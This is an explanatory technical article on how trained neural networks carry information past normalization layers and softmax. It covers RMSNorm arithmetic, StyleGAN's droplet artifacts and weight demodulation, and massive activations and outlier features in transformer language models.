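# How trained networks pass information around normalization layers and other architectural limits

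## What normalization layers and softmax remove

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a chain of simple arithmetic operations. People choose the operations and their order, which together make up the architecture. Training then automatically sets the millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, that the operations use. Some parts of an architecture are designed to exclude information. For example, a layer may erase the overall size of the numbers passing through it, or a filter may cover only a small patch of an image. Training sometimes produces parameters that carry the excluded information past these parts anyway, by a route the designer did not plan. Several of these routes run through normalization layers, which rescale numbers using statistics computed from those same numbers, and through softmax, the operation that divides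 up attention in language models.

### Activations, training and the residual stream

A network's activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input. In an image network, they form grids called feature maps, or channels, each of which holds one learned filter's responses at every position in the picture. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers whose length (commonly 4,096) stays the same from the first layer to the last.

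Training begins with more or less random parameters. A loss function measures how wrong the outputs are. For a language model, the loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. Calculus gives the gradient, which measures how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter were changed slightly on its own. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss on a small batch of examples, and repeats this many thousands of times. The calculation doesn't include the designer's reasons for adding a layer, so training can end up with an odd arrangement of parameters if it lowers the loss and small steps lead there.

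Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention blocks, where tokens exchange information, with feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Each token starts as a vector, and each block takes its input from the tokens' current vectors and adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls each token's running sum the residual stream. Whatever a block adds to the stream stays there until a later block cancels it.

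The position of the normalization matters a good deal. The original transformer normalized after the addition, so every block passed on a normalized vector: new x = Norm(x + F(x)), where F is the block. Most current models use the pre-norm layout instead:

new x = x + F(Norm(x))

In the pre-norm layout, the block works on a normalized copy of the stream and adds its raw output back to the stream. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) explained in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* that in the older layout, gradients near the output are large at the start of training, so the step size has to begin very small and "warm up". Their older-style German-to-English model reached a translation score (BLEU) of 8.45 without warm-up and about 34 with it. Pre-norm models trained well without warm-up. However, nothing in the pre-norm layout limits the stream itself. Each block receives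 a bounded input, but one coordinate of the stream can grow into the thousands and stay there for dozens of layers.

### One formula, several choices of axis

Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, put the main methods for image networks into a single formula. Each activation x becomes

x̂ = (x − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of some set of activations that includes x itself. (A tiny constant added to the variance prevents division by zero.) The methods differ in which set they use.

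| Method | Takes its statistics over | Separate statistics for |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | all positions and all examples in the batch | each channel |
| Instance normalization | all positions | each channel of each example |
| Group normalization | all positions in a group of channels | each group in each example |
| Layer normalization, image network | all positions and channels | each example |
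| Layer normalization, transformer | all coordinates of the vector | each token |
| RMSNorm, transformer | all coordinates of the vector, with no mean | each token |

RMSNorm comes from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. They suspected that subtracting the mean contributed little, dropped it, and divided by the root mean square alone:

RMS(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) / d), and each coordinate becomes xᵢ / RMS(x)

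RMSNorm kept quality comparable to layer normalization and reduced running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) describes RMSNorm as widely adopted.

After the division, all these methods multiply by a learned scale γ, and most add a learned shift β, each with one value per channel or coordinate. After training, γ and β are the same for every input.

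### What disappears

A feature map with three positions holding 1, 2 and 3 has mean 2 and standard deviation about 0.82, so instance normalization returns −1.22, 0 and 1.22. It returns the same three numbers for a map holding 10, 20 and 30, which has mean 20 and standard deviation about 8.2, and for a map holding 101, 102 and 103. Normalization preserves the pattern but removes its strength and base level. The learned scale and shift cannot restore them, because the layer applies the same scale and shift to all three maps.

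Batch normalization removes less, because during training every image in the batch shares the same μ and σ for a given channel. An image with ten times its neighbours' contrast still has ten times their contrast afterwards. After training, the layer uses fixed averages, so it applies a constant linear rescaling. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) wanted to keep this information, and warned in *Batch Normalization* that statistics taken from a single example discard "the absolute scale of activations".

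Whether losing contrast matters depends on the task. When Wu and He trained the same image classifier with different normalizations, its error was 23.6 percent with batch normalization and 28.4 percent with instance normalization. They attribute the weaker result to instance normalization ignoring relations between channels, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of losing contrast.

Before applying its learned scale, RMSNorm keeps a vector's direction but removes its length. It divides the vector by its RMS, so multiplying the input by any positive number scales both equally and leaves the output unchanged. Every output at this stage has length √d, where d is the vector's dimension.

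Softmax turns a list of scores z₁ to zₙ into positive weights:

weightᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Each attention head in a block computes scores for how well the current token matches each token it may draw on. Softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens (their value vectors). Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the weights, so three scores of 0 and three scores of −9 both give weights of one third. Softmax thus removes the overall level of the match. If nothing in the text is relevant, low scores for every token can't indicate this, because the weights still sum to one. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) describes this as the lack of a "null pathway".

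### The shared denominator

RMSNorm and softmax both divide every entry by a quantity computed from all the entries. If an earlier layer makes one entry very large, the division makes all the others small, even though the earlier layer didn't change them.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Alibaba's Qwen team, builds a general account of extreme values in language models on this observation and calls the effect outlier-driven rescaling. The paper contrasts it with pointwise functions such as Dynamic Tanh, which replaces each x with γ·tanh(αx) + β. Each output of a pointwise function depends only on its own input coordinate, so a large value in one coordinate does not change the other outputs.

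If a token's vector has 4,096 coordinates, of which 4,095 have size 1 and the last has size a, then its RMS is √((4,095 + a²) / 4,096).

| Size of the outlier (a) | RMS | Each ordinary coordinate after RMSNorm | The outlier after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 15.5 |
| 64 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 45.3 |
| 640 | 10.05 | 0.10 | 63.7 |
| 6,400 | 100.0 | 0.01 | 64.0 |

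In a vector of 4,096 coordinates, one that is sixteen times the normal size adds little to the sum of squares. At 64 times the normal size, the square root of 4,096, it contributes as much as all the others together. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) proves that no coordinate can exceed √d after RMSNorm, which is also 64 here. Once an outlier is a few hundred times the normal size, further growth hardly changes its own output and almost only shrinks the other coordinates.

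The outlier is still much larger than its neighbours after normalization, and it would dominate the next computation if the learned scale did not shrink it. In models with such outliers, Qiu and colleagues found scales as low as 0.006 for the affected coordinates, against an average near 1. A scale of 0.006 reduces 63.7 to about 0.4. They also proved that the root mean square of the output is at most the layer's largest learned scale times √(1 − r² + s²r²), where r is the outlier's share of the vector's length and s is the ratio of the outlier's learned scale to the largest one. When s is near zero, this bound falls as the outlier grows. For the outlier of 640, r² is about 0.99, so the bound is about a tenth of the largest scale.

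A fixed outlier also preserves information about length that normalization would otherwise remove. If the outlier stays at 640 and the ordinary coordinates double from 1 to 2, their outputs rise from 0.0995 to 0.196, almost doubling. Without the outlier, the outputs would be exactly 1 in both cases. The outlier makes up so much of the total that changing the other coordinates barely changes the total, so the layer divides them by a nearly constant number. The whole output vector still has length 64, as the formula requires, but the information about length is now in its direction.

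A network can do the same with softmax. If a hundred tokens each have a score of 0, each gets 1 percent of the attention. If one token with a score of 7 is added, it gets about 92 percent, and the other hundred share the remaining 8 percent. If the added token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output shrinks to about a twelfth of its former size. Language models contain tokens that attract attention in this way, called attention sinks.

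Gradient descent can train a network to control its normalization statistics. In RMSNorm, a small change in coordinate j changes the output at another coordinate i at a rate of −xᵢxⱼ / (d·RMS³). This rate is tiny for ordinary values and grows with xⱼ until xⱼ begins to dominate the RMS. For batch normalization, Ioffe and Szegedy insisted that the gradient must account for how the statistics depend on the parameters. In their first experiments, they computed the statistics outside the gradient step, and the model diverged. The gradient path that makes normalization trainable therefore also lets training change the statistics.

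### Why designers want the limits

The most common reason to normalize activations is to keep training stable. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) focuses on recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step of a sequence. Activations in these networks tend to grow or shrink at each step, which makes the gradients explode or vanish. Removing the scale at each step stops this drift. With batch normalization, Ioffe and Szegedy matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier in one-fourteenth of the training steps. They attributed the improvement to steadier inputs to each layer, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the cause as still debated and mentions a smoother loss function as another possible explanation.

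*Instance Normalization* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2016) introduced instance normalization for networks that repaint a photograph in the style of a given picture. They reasoned that the result should take its contrast from the style picture, so the network should discard the photograph's own contrast. Replacing batch normalization with instance normalization greatly improved the images. *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017) tested this explanation. The advantage of instance normalization persisted when all the training photographs had the same contrast, but mostly vanished when they all had roughly the same style. The layer therefore seems to remove something closer to style in general than to contrast alone. This makes it useful for replacing one style with another, as the image generator StyleGAN does.

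Other limits restrict which positions can affect an output. A convolutional filter covers a few neighbouring positions, and a stack of filters covers a wider but still bounded region, its receptive field. *Spooky Action at a Distance* (Pfrommer, Ma et al., 2025) gives the example of a robot planner that depends on this locality to stitch pieces of known trajectories into new ones. A normalization layer that takes a mean over the entire trajectory conflicts with this locality, because the mean depends on positions far outside any receptive field.

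Some designers also build a layer whose units each stand for a named concept, such as wing colour in a bird classifier, so that a person can check what a decision rested on. The check is reliable only if the unit for wing colour carries information about wing colour and nothing else. Researchers who analyse trained networks also make simplifying assumptions about layers. Elhage and colleagues left layer normalization out of their analysis, on the grounds that it merges into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". That was a sensible simplification for their small models, but an outlier controls this variable scaling.

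### What it means to get around a limit

A network gets around a limit when its output depends on something that the designer meant a layer to exclude, through operations that the architecture permits. RMSNorm's outputs still have length √d and softmax weights still sum to one, but the designer drew the wrong conclusion from these properties about what information later layers receive. "Getting around" a limit does not imply that the network intends anything, since gradient descent follows only the loss.

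The definition suggests a test in which an experimenter changes the excluded quantity, holds everything else fixed, and sees whether the output changes. If it does, blocking the suspected route should make the dependence disappear. A huge activation is not enough evidence by itself, because it may be a by-product of the optimizer's steps, and later layers may not use it.

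## Droplet artifacts in StyleGAN

StyleGAN is an image generator that NVIDIA researchers presented in 2018. It became known for realistic faces, and also for a small shiny blob that appeared in many of them, often where the hair met the background. *Learn to spot fake faces at a glance*, a web guide from Which Face Is Real?, compared the blobs to water splotches on old photographic prints and called them "a dead giveaway". The developers later found the blob inside the network for almost every image, and argued that it carried information about signal strength past instance normalization. A second research group attributed it to random noise and amplification.

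### The generator and its styles

StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real photographs. The generator's loss is high when the discriminator classifies its images as fake, so training tends to remove any flaw the discriminator can detect.

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN. Earlier generators fed a vector of random numbers, the latent code, into the first layer. StyleGAN instead starts every image from the same learned 4×4 grid. A separate eight-layer network turns the latent code into a second vector of 512 numbers, called w, which adjusts each of the 18 layers that produce the image. There are two of these layers at each resolution from 4×4 to 1024×1024.

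In each layer, a convolution combines the existing feature maps into new ones. The layer then adds random noise to every pixel, which supplies details such as the exact placement of hairs. Last comes adaptive instance normalization, or AdaIN:

output map i = sᵢ · (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ + bᵢ

The fraction is the instance normalization of the feature map xᵢ. The scales sᵢ and shifts bᵢ make up the layer's style. Each is a weighted sum of the numbers in w plus a constant, so the style differs from image to image, unlike the fixed γ and β of an ordinary normalization layer.

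The normalization erases the scale that the previous style set, so each style affects only one convolution before the next style overrides it. A user can therefore mix two faces by taking the styles for some layers from one face and the rest from the other. Styles for the layers up to 8×8 resolution determine pose, face shape and eyeglasses, while those from 64×64 upward mainly determine colours and fine texture.

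### A spike that sets the scale

In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) examined the feature maps behind the blobs, which they called droplets. The droplet starts to appear at around 64×64 resolution. From there on it is present in every feature map and gets stronger as the resolution rises, even when it is barely visible in the finished image. They found this puzzling because the discriminator should have been able to detect such a consistent flaw.

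Karras and colleagues traced the droplet artifacts to AdaIN. Because AdaIN normalizes each feature map separately, the next convolution receives no information about which of two maps responded more strongly. They hypothesized that the generator gets around this by producing a strong, localized spike. The spike dominates the map's statistics and so determines the scale of the rest of the map.

For example, if half of the 256 pixels in a 16×16 feature map equal a and the other half equal −a, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is a. Instance normalization therefore returns +1 and −1 whatever a is. The table gives the amplitude of the ordinary pixels after one pixel is replaced with a spike and the map is normalized. Amplitude here means half the gap between the high and low ordinary pixels.

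| Spike | a | Standard deviation of the map | Amplitude of ordinary pixels afterwards | Spike afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 | – |
| none | 2 | 2.00 | 1.000 | – |
| 160 | 1 | 10.03 | 0.100 | 15.9 |
| 160 | 2 | 10.18 | 0.197 | 15.7 |
| 320 | 1 | 19.99 | 0.050 | 15.9 |
| 320 | 2 | 20.06 | 0.100 | 15.9 |

With a spike of 160, the map with a = 2 comes out almost twice as strong as the map with a = 1. Doubling the spike to 320 halves the amplitudes, so the network can also weaken the rest of a map by increasing one pixel's value. Qiu and colleagues describe the same effect in language models as outlier-driven rescaling. The spike works equally well anywhere in the map, because the mean and standard deviation don't depend on pixel positions.

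A spike could lower the loss by letting a feature's actual strength through normalization. The style already sets a scale for each map in each image, but that scale is only a weighted sum of the numbers in w. A feature's strength at an earlier layer depends on w through many nonlinear steps, and on the noise as well, so a weighted sum can't reproduce it in general. This doesn't establish that StyleGAN's spikes serve this purpose.

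The Reddit user stpidhorskyi, in *Removing blob artifact from StyleGAN generations without retraining. Inspired by StyleGAN2*, had earlier made a different guess, that the network needed some maps with a mostly negative background. Instance normalization otherwise prevents this by forcing the mean to zero, but the spikes in the trained network were positive, so the other pixels in the map became mostly negative after normalization. In the example above, a spike of 320 with a = 1 does make every other pixel negative. However, AdaIN's shift bᵢ can lower a whole map without a spike, so this would be a roundabout solution. The same post called the explanation based on relative magnitudes "very plausible".

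### Removing the normalization, and a missing droplet

Karras and colleagues found that the droplets disappeared completely when they removed the normalization step from the generator. This ties the droplets to instance normalization, but any explanation that blames normalization would predict the same result.

The second piece of evidence comes from the rare images, perhaps one in a thousand, in which the droplet fails to form and the picture is badly corrupted. In the supplemental material to the same paper, Karras, Laine and colleagues compared such an image with a normal one at successive resolutions. At 64×64 the two look similar. At 128×128 the normal image has a clear droplet, while the other has none and the facial features in its normalized map are stronger than they should be. At 256×256 the corrupted image's values overshoot. Several spurious droplets then form at higher resolutions,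 and the final face is ruined. They concluded that the generator "fully relies on" the droplet.

The spike hypothesis predicts this sequence. Deleting the spike of 160 from the 16×16 example raises the ordinary pixels from 0.1 to 1, and a tenfold increase would put the next layer's input far outside the range it was trained on. However, the comparison shows only one corrupted image in detail, and nobody deleted the droplet on purpose, so whatever stopped it from forming could also have damaged the image in another way.

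### The rival account: noise and amplification

Tan, Wen and Yang thought the underlying cause was still an open question in *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021). In their account, the droplet begins by chance. A layer has up to 512 feature maps, and the noise inputs add random variation to them. Training constrains the background much less than the face. Some map in some layer is therefore likely to contain a few unusually large values away from the face. Convolutions spread this spot into other maps, and instance normalization amplifies it.

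They derived the size of the amplification. Suppose that a spot covers a share α of a map and has mean magnitude μ₁, while the rest has mean magnitude μ₂. The mean of the whole map is αμ₁ + (1 − α)μ₂. If the spot is much stronger than everything else and fairly uniform, the standard deviation is about μ₁√(α(1 − α)). Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation leaves the spot with a value of about

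√((1 − α) / α)

For 4 pixels in a 32×32 map, α is 1/256 and the result is about 16. A feature that covers a quarter of the map, such as a patch of hair, reaches only about 1.7.

Instance normalization amplifies a spot only in comparison with other maps. It divides a whole map by a single number, so it can't make a spot larger relative to the other pixels' variation in the same map. In the earlier example, it reduced the spike from 160 to 16. But if a map is zero everywhere except for a faint spot of 0.1 in one pixel out of 256, that pixel also comes out at 16. The next convolution adds up many maps, and a value of 16 easily outweighs values near 1.7. The formula assumes that the spot already stands out from its surroundings, so it describes how a spot survives and grows after something else has started it.

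The account explains the droplet's appearance well. A spot must be large enough for the 3×3 filters to pass it on, but small enough for the amplification to be strong. This limits how much droplets vary in size and makes it rare for one image to have several. Pixels in the middle of a spot have neighbours with large values on all sides, while pixels at the edge have only a few, so the spot fades outward and becomes round.

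Tan and colleagues ran several tests:

- They generated the same face repeatedly with new noise each time. The face barely changed, but the droplet moved. They concluded that the noise triggers the droplet and that the learned generator does not. (The noise is random in ordinary use, although the supplement by Karras and colleagues reports that an optimizer allowed to adjust it will store picture content there.)
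- They trained a version of StyleGAN without noise inputs and switched off individual feature maps. Switching off the map at 8×8 resolution that was most active at the droplet moved the droplet elsewhere without removing it. Switching off the strongest map at the new location moved it again.
- At 128×128, switching off single maps changed only the droplet's colour or texture. Its location stayed the same even when they switched off every map but one. By this stage the spot had spread to most of the maps, with values about ten times those of the face.
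- They retrained the generator with one component changed at a time. The droplets persisted when they removed the noise inputs, the mapping network, the blurring or the style scaling, and when they switched to a different set of face photographs. They disappeared only with pixel normalization.

StyleGAN's predecessor used pixel normalization, which divides the values in all the maps at each pixel by their root mean square. A spike at one pixel therefore doesn't affect the others, and the maps keep their relative sizes at each pixel. With this method, the pictures had no droplets but were worse overall. Tan and colleagues then let each map use a learned mixture of the two normalizations, starting from pure instance normalization. During training, the later layers moved mostly to pixel normalization, while the early ones kept more instance normalization. The droplets disappeared, and the pictures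 looked better than with pixel normalization alone.

### Which observations each account explains

| Observation | The spike sets the scale | Normalization amplifies a chance spot |
|---|---|---|
| Droplets disappear with a different normalization | Explained | Explained |
| New noise moves the droplet but not the face | Compatible, since a spike works at any position | Explained |
| Droplets form without noise inputs | Explained | Needs another source for the first spot |
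| Droplets are small, round and usually single | Smallness only, since a small spike damages less of the picture | Explained |
| Switching off an early map moves the droplet | Not predicted | Explained, since the next strongest spot takes over |
| Without a droplet, facial features become too strong and the picture breaks | Explained | Not explained |

New noise moves the droplet, but a generator trained without any noise still produces one, so noise can influence where the droplet appears without causing it. The ablations suggest that the trained parameters also play a part. Tan and colleagues found that the same map at 8×8 resolution often determined the droplet's location in many different images, which would not happen by chance alone, and that the learned constants behind that map's scale and shift were unusually large.

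The missing-droplet image, however, does not by itself show that the droplet carries useful information. If a strong spot appeared in almost every image generated during training, for any reason, gradient descent would adjust the later layers to the small amplitudes that normalization leaves in the rest of the image. An image without the spot would then break even if the spot had never carried useful information. A better test would change the strength of one feature before normalization, both with and without the spot, and measure how much of the change reaches the final image. Neither paper reports such a test.

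The two accounts can both be right because they mostly address different stages of training. Chance variation and amplification could produce a spot early on, and gradient descent could then keep and strengthen it because it lets the generator control scale. The evidence is strongest that the droplet depends on normalization, and next strongest that the trained generator relies on the droplet. The claim that the spike carries signal strength from earlier layers is consistent with the arithmetic and the corrupted image, but it remains an inference.

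Similar droplets have also appeared outside StyleGAN. In *Separating Content and Style for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) often saw them in a network that uses AdaIN for tasks such as turning cat faces into human faces. They kept instance normalization but passed the style's scale and shift through a function that holds both between 0 and 1. This limits how much a layer can amplify a map after normalizing it.

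### Weight demodulation

The simplest repair would have been to delete the normalization, which Karras and colleagues note removes the droplets and slightly improves image quality. But a style can enlarge some maps tenfold or more, and without normalization that enlargement would carry through to all later layers, so users could no longer control coarse and fine features separately. StyleGAN2, the revised generator, therefore needed a way to cancel each style's effect on scale.

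Its method, weight demodulation, works on the convolution's weights and never measures the feature maps. It has two steps. The first multiplies the weights instead of the maps by the style:

w′ᵢⱼₖ = sᵢ · wᵢⱼₖ

Here i numbers the input maps, j the output maps and k the positions within the filter. The second step asks how large the output would be if the input values were independent and had a standard deviation of 1. Variances of independent values add up, so the standard deviation of output map j would be the square root of its summed squared weights. Dividing by this quantity brings it back to 1:

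w″ᵢⱼₖ = w′ᵢⱼₖ / √(Σ w′ᵢⱼₖ² + ε)

The sum runs over i and k, and ε is the usual tiny constant.

For example, suppose an output map combines two input maps with weights 3 and 4. The square root of the sum of their squares is 5, and dividing by it gives weights of 0.6 and 0.8. If the style scales the first map by 10, the weights become 30 and 4, and the same normalization reduces them to 0.991 and 0.132. The first map now dominates the mixture, as the style specifies, but the expected size of the output is still 1.

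The divisor in demodulation depends only on the weights and the style, so a spike can't influence it. In the 16×16 example, a pixel at 160 would pass through as one large value and leave the other 255 pixels unchanged. There is also less reason for a spike to form, because the layer removes the expected effect of the style but keeps the variation produced by the particular image. A map with a = 2 therefore comes out twice as strong as a map with a = 1. Because demodulation removes both a spike's effect on normalization and the apparent need for one, its success doesn't settle the dispute between the two accounts.

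The droplets disappeared from the images and the feature maps, and control over the styles remained. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), the standard quality score, compares generated and real images statistically, and lower is better. It barely changed for faces, from 4.40 to 4.39, and improved from 3.27 to 3.04 for cars. For faces, the share of generated images that resembled real ones fell from 0.721 to 0.702, while the share of real images within the generator's range rose from 0.399 to 0.425. FID was evidently not very sensitive to droplets that people could easily see.

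### What fixed scaling gives up

Demodulation is a weaker limit than instance normalization, as Karras and colleagues acknowledged, because it relies on the input maps having a standard deviation of 1. In *Feature Proliferation*, Song, Liang and colleagues (2023) measured these maps for 10,000 StyleGAN2 images and found that their standard deviations were not 1. Occasionally a map has abnormally large values, and nothing scales it down. It dominates many of the next layer's outputs, which dominate even more outputs in the layer after that, and the image ends up with a visible flaw.

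Song and colleagues tested this in both directions. Setting one such map to zero in an early layer repaired a flawed picture, and inserting the map into a good picture produced a similar flaw. The droplet evidence lacks this kind of deliberate intervention. Their remedy, which needs no retraining, measures how many standard deviations a map's average lies from its usual value. If that number, r, is above 2, the remedy divides the map by 2r. They also found the problem in StyleGAN3, a later version that kept demodulation but closed a different leak of information about pixel positions.

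The original AdaIN generator showed no significant spread of this kind. This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that instance normalization is the amplifier, because the two findings concern different maps. Instance normalization scales down a map that is large throughout, but it amplifies a map whose strength is concentrated in a few pixels. Replacing it removed the droplets but left the network exposed to maps that are large throughout.

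In *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2023), Karras, Aittala and colleagues at NVIDIA later applied the same idea to diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step. They found that activations kept growing throughout training, even though group normalization controlled the input to each block. Adding group normalization to the main path as well made the pictures much worse. They suggested a link to StyleGAN, where they said the layers had "learned to bypass" excessive normalization. They presented the spike explanation as an established finding without adding a new test.

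They again divided each set of weights by its own length, which stopped the growth and improved the FID from 6.96 to 3.75. With this and a further control on the weights, they could remove all the group normalization layers. They added back a quarter as many pixel normalization layers, and the FID went from 3.02 to 2.71. The same step included some smaller changes, which they judged roughly neutral. They object to normalizing over a whole image because it forces every part of the image to affect every other part. Attention also connects distant parts, but the network can learn when to use that connection.

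The design includes an extra input channel that always equals 1, which resembles a spike that the researchers supplied themselves. They had removed the constant terms from all the layers and worried that the network might then have trouble detecting the overall scale of its input. As a precaution, they added the channel to give the network a fixed value to compare the others with.

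## Massive activations and outlier features in transformers

Transformer language models also contain values far larger than their neighbours. A massive activation is an extreme value in a few fixed coordinates of a few tokens, usually including the first token of the text. An outlier feature is a coordinate that is unusually large for most tokens. Both can dominate the denominator of a normalization layer, as the spike in StyleGAN does. The comparison with StyleGAN goes back at least to 2022, when a commenter on an online forum likened its droplets to a very large direction in the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-2. The commenter guessed that this direction might preserve some information about scale after layer normalization. Later evidence gives this guess some support for outlier features, but massive activations seem mostly to supply the model with a constant.

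### The two kinds in four models

Qiu and colleagues ran the same texts through four models with downloadable weights: Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Next, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and DeepSeek-V3. They recorded the residual stream at every layer and ranked the coordinates by average size.

| Model | Massive activations on the first token | Outlier feature on most tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Above 1,000, in coordinates 1423 and 1806 | Coordinate 1423 |
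| DeepSeek-V3 | Present | Present |
| Qwen3-Next | None (largest value in the stream: 38.5) | Coordinate 1572 |
| GPT-OSS | None | Present |

In Qwen3-235B, coordinate 1423 has a massive activation on the first token and is an outlier feature on most other tokens, so distinguishing the two requires looking at the pattern across tokens.

Qwen3-Next multiplies the output of attention by a learned gate, and GPT-OSS adds a learned term to the softmax denominator, which lets a head give little attention to any real token. Both models have outlier features but no massive activations. This suggests that massive activations are related to attention and outlier features to something else, although the four models differ in many other ways.

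### What deletion did to trained models

Early evidence that these values matter came from removing them. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva et al., 2021) studied BERT and its relatives, which learn by filling in blanked-out words. In the older layout these models use, each layer ends with layer normalization, and the outliers appear in its learned scale and shift. Setting both to zero at one coordinate in every layer removes that coordinate throughout the model. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, two outlier coordinates account for 48 of these numbers, fewer than one in a million of the model's weights. Zeroing them raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85, while zeroing 48 numbers at random coordinates gave a loss of 2.00.

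In a second experiment, Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on a set of language tasks and then deleted its two outlier coordinates, which lowered scores by 8.6 to 44.1 points depending on the task. When they deleted the same coordinates before fine-tuning, scores fell by at most 2.9 points, because four passes through the task data were enough for the remaining weights to compensate. Deleting an outlier from a finished model therefore measures how far the other weights have adapted to it, and is much weaker evidence that the model could not have learned to do without it.

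Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) encountered outliers while compressing models in *LLM.int8()*. A simple way to store activations in 8 bits is to divide them all by the largest absolute value, multiply by 127 and round to whole numbers. If the largest value is 60 and most are near 1, most of them become 1, 2 or 3 and lose nearly all their detail. The largest value is another shared denominator, but here engineers chose it and training did not exploit it. In models of about 6.7 billion parameters, they found outliers in every layer and at 75 percent of positions, but in only six coordinates, which matches the pattern of outlier features. Zeroing those six coordinates raised perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, by 600 to 1,000 percent, compared with about 0.1 percent for the same number of random coordinates. They therefore kept the outlier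 coordinates in 16 bits and compressed the rest.

Sun, Chen and colleagues introduced the name "massive activations" in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). In LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, they found the extreme values in two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. Across models, such values can be 100,000 times the size of others. They stay nearly the same whatever the text, and the paper calls them "indispensable bias terms". A bias is a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input. According to Qiu and colleagues, clipping massive activations in a trained model often makes its output close to random.

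### One block writes the value, another removes it

Sun, Canziani and colleagues, a separate group, traced in 2026 how the value arises. They counted attention and feed-forward blocks separately, which gives LLaMA2-7B 64 blocks. The first token's vector has ordinary values until the fourth block, a feed-forward block, adds the extreme ones. These stay nearly unchanged until the 62nd block, also a feed-forward block, adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, the 14th adds the extreme values and the 70th and 72nd remove them.

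The long plateau in between follows from the pre-norm layout, because whatever a block adds to the residual stream stays there. The intermediate blocks also write to the same coordinates, but their contributions are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

The amplification happens inside the feed-forward block, which in these models computes

output = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate · h) ⊙ (W_up · h))

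Here h is the token's normalized vector. W_gate and W_up each turn it into a long list of weighted sums, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and W_down mixes the products into the output coordinates. SiLU is the function z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to z when z is large and positive. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU changes almost nothing for the tokens with massive activations. For these tokens, the block is therefore multiplying pairs of weighted sums of h, which makes each output coordinate approximately a quadratic function of h.

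For most output coordinates this quadratic function is unremarkable. For the few that carry massive activations, one term outweighs all the others:

outputₖ ≈ λₖ · (s · h)² = λₖ · d · cos²θ

Here, s is a fixed unit vector, θ is the angle between s and h, and λₖ is a large constant for coordinate k. The factor d appears because RMSNorm gives h a length of √d. With d = 4,096, cos²θ averages 1/4,096 when h points in a random direction, so the output is about λₖ. At an angle of 60 degrees, cos²θ is 0.25 and the output is 1,024 times λₖ. The block can therefore produce very different outputs for two tokens whose input vectors have the same length.

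The affected coordinates share nearly the same direction s and differ only in λₖ, so they always become extreme together and in almost fixed proportions. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced the trigger to a single coordinate of the block's input, at a fixed position in each model. When that coordinate is large enough (or small enough, in some models), the output again approaches a quadratic form built from a few columns of W_down. The two descriptions agree if s points mostly along that coordinate.

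Sun, Canziani and colleagues then placed each token in a model's vocabulary at the start of a text. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens developed massive activations there, and the share was at least 98.4 percent in all seven models they tested. The same tokens rarely developed them at later positions, so position matters far more than meaning. Most of the exceptions at the start of the text were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose starting vectors had hardly changed during training.

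This happens because of attention. A token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and its attention weights must sum to one. The first token has no predecessors, so every head gives it a weight of 1 on itself, whatever the scores. The attention block then just multiplies the token's normalized vector by one fixed matrix, and training can shape that matrix to turn almost any token towards s. Periods and line breaks end up in nearly the same situation because several heads in the early layers make them attend almost entirely to themselves.

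### From many tokens to one vector

After the step-up block, normalization removes most of what distinguished these tokens from each other. Suppose a token's vector has two extreme coordinates, 2,000 and 1,000, and 4,094 ordinary ones of size 1. Its root mean square is about 35, so RMSNorm turns the extreme coordinates into 57.2 and 28.6 and the ordinary ones into 0.03. Doubling both extreme coordinates leaves their normalized values at 57.2 and 28.6, because their ratio hasn't changed.

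If a second token had the same two extreme values but the opposite sign in every ordinary coordinate, the cosine similarity between the two vectors would still be above 0.998, where 1 means identical directions. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured similarities approaching 1 between tokens that had differed considerably before the step-up block.

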